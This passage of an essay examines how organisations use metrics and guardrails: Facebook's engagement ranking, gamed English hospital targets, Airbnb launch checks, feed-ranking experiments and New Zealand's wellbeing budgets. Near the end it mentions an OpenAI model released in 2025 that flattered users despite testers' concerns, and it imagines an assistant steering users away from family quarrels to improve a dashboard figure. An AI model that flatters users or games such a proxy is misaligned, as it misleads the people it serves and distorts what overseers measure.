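Facebook made some of the fixes its researchers proposed. One part of its ranking system favoured posts that people were likely to reshare or comment on further down a chain of shares. In spring 2020 the company stopped using that part for posts about health and civic matters, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. That year it also cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five times that of a like to one and a half times, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

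The staff responsible for content quality wanted to remove the boost for reshares from other kinds of posts too. An undated internal Facebook plan proposed checking the change's effects on inflammatory content, misinformation and growth, which is how guardrail metrics are meant to work. But when Anna Stepanov, who led the work, briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020, she reported that the company would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook had introduced MSI in the name of wellbeing, but was now using it as a guardrail to protect engagement from attempts to reduce harm.

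The company denied that it had put profit first. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg pointed out that the company had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had grown for decades before social media existed. Both points are fair, and they suggest the original aim may have been sincere. They don't explain why the company kept the reshare boost after its own tests had linked it to false content.

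### Stars for English hospitals

English hospitals faced more indicators and much stronger pressure. From 2001 to 2005 the government rated each organisation that ran a hospital or ambulance service from zero to three stars every year. The rating depended mostly on a few key targets, chiefly for waiting times, and partly on a longer list of indicators that included clinical care and patients' experience. In the first year twelve hospitals received no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

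Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found large improvements in a 2006 study. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only about 5% did. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only about 40%, but after the target began to count towards the stars, even the worst services came close to 70%. A faster ambulance directly benefits someone having a heart attack, so a target can do good even when it omits some things that matter.

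But some of the reported improvement wasn't real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some services' records showed a suspicious number of arrivals just under eight minutes. Hospitals sometimes left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. This improved the hospitals' figures but left fewer ambulances free to answer calls.

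The worst harm occurred at Bristol Eye Hospital. It had a target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments, and it met the target partly by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. At least 25 people lost some of their sight over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards only some of a worker's tasks. The many other indicators in the rating didn't prevent it because none of them covered the cancelled and delayed appointments.

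The government dropped the star ratings in 2005. Bevan and Hood suggested making it harder for managers to predict exactly what inspectors would measure, and checking the data for gaming, rather than giving up on targets altogether. Nobody had systematically checked for gaming, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

### Where broader measures helped

Guardrails work best when a bad result forces someone to act. In 2021 Airbnb, the accommodation-booking company, described a system that checks how product tests affect measures important to other teams, such as revenue and how fast pages load. If a new feature appears to damage one of these measures too much, its makers must discuss it with the people affected before launching it. The system flagged about 25 tests a month. About 20 of those features eventually launched, and about five did not.

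Those numbers suggest that a guardrail can stop some launches while letting most go ahead. But Airbnb was protecting business measures that respond within days, and a guardrail for loneliness would need a much longer test.

Social media researchers have tested whether feeds improve when the ranking uses something other than engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based system and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

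In the 2023 version of the study, by Milli and colleagues, the tweets Twitter had chosen expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the other political side. People did not prefer the political tweets the system selected for them. When the researchers rearranged the tweets according to what people said they wanted, the feed was less angry and less partisan, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with users' existing views. Nobody used the rearranged feed in daily life, so its effects over several months are unknown.

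Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on ranking agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about individual posts and use those predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. Engagement still has the most influence on ranking, partly because users click far more often than they answer surveys.

Some forms of engagement also reflect people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values reported by 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's ranking favoured did not, with a correlation of −0.15. People's likes and reposts mostly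 fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, probably because people often reply to argue.

X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, close to the 30 points Facebook gave a significant comment. Both companies gave the most weight to the kind of response that arguments produce. The evidence on replies is thin, since only 149 participants supplied any usable likes, reposts or replies, but it suggests that a company could improve its ranking just by reweighting data it already has.

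The largest test of alternative ranking systems ran for six months around the 2024 American election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to randomly assign 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some moved constructive posts up, one added news from reliable sources, and others replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about the parties.

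Pooling the five alternatives gave these results:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between party supporters | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | 22 seconds less a day |
| Time on Reddit | 12 seconds less a day |
| Time on X | 19 seconds more a day |
| Wellbeing | No detectable effect |

The drop in hostility is small, though Stray and colleagues compare it to reversing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. The result is barely statistically significant, and the researchers examined ten main outcomes, which makes a fluke more likely, but an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar effect. The changes in time spent are small enough that a company would have little basis for claiming that less divisive ranking would ruin it.

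Measuring several outcomes also helps a team choose among the alternatives. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but gave people noticeably worse experiences. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced hostility by almost as much, 0.042, with no significant loss of good experiences. A team that looked only at hostility would have had no reason to prefer either. The differences between the alternatives are uncertain, so a team would have reason to test the second one further before releasing it to everyone.

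In a related experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 social media users for six weeks. Among those users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect, so the disruption to people's feeds can't explain the harm. The researchers think that people learn from even hostile posts what their friends and political allies are talking about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities and organisations.

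Stray and colleagues found no harm to wellbeing from their alternatives, one of which moved toxic posts down the feed. Users who scroll far enough can still see those posts, which may be why the results differ. A company that judged its filter by how much toxicity it removed would have called the second experiment a success. If an AI assistant learned to steer users away from every quarrel with their relatives, a company whose dashboard counted quarrels could make the same mistake.

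### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand's government put far less pressure on its measures. Its Treasury published a living standards dashboard in 2018, and the following year Jacinda Ardern's government presented what it called a wellbeing budget. Its five priorities included children's wellbeing and mental health, which received a NZ$1.9 billion package. Ministers asking for money had to explain how their plans would improve people's lives.

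In 2020 parliament wrote the approach into law. Each government had to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide its budget, and the Treasury had to report on the country's wellbeing at least once every four years. But the law didn't set target levels for the indicators or specify what a government had to do if one got worse. Nobody would lose a job over the figures, as the English hospital chiefs had, so officials had little reason to game them or act on them.

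The Treasury's first report, in 2022, drew attention to young people's mental health, educational achievement and the cost of housing. The law did not require the government to change anything in response. The dashboard's own effect is hard to judge, because a government that cared about mental health could have spent the NZ$1.9 billion without one.

The approach depended on ministers who believed in it, because a dashboard that no decision depended on was easy to give up. The coalition that took office after the 2023 election stopped presenting wellbeing budgets, and in 2025 it put forward a bill to repeal the 2020 requirements. The new ministers may have cared just as much about people's lives, since they could argue that a stronger economy would improve them more than another report would.

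### Who could have stopped it

The cases differ in whether anyone measured the harm, and in what the people with the power to prevent it had reason to do:

| Case | Was the harm measured? | Who could have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not before launch; testers noticed something wrong | Managers, who trusted the product test |
| Facebook, 2018 | Yes, after launch | Zuckerberg, who did not want to lose MSI |
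| Bristol Eye Hospital | Not by the targets | Managers, whose rating depended on new patients |
| New Zealand | Yes, by the Treasury | Ministers, who had no duty to respond |

A test for sycophancy might well have stopped the release of HH, because OpenAI's managers had only testers' impressions to weigh against favourable figures. Another survey would probably have done little at Facebook, where researchers had already identified the problem and a way to reduce it. Facebook needed someone who could approve the fix even if engagement fell. Deciding how much harm is too much before a test begins would help, because once the results arrive, a manager can always find a reason why the gain is worth it.

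A threshold set in advance works only for harms that somebody has thought of measuring. For other harms, a company could let its testers delay a launch for, say, two weeks while someone investigates their concern. For HH, that might have been long enough to write a rough test for flattery. The testers would sometimes be wrong, and users would then wait two weeks for a better model, which is a minor delay unless it happens with every update.

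Under its new policy, OpenAI has committed to blocking launches because of testers' concerns as well as test scores. But the same managers are still responsible for growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.
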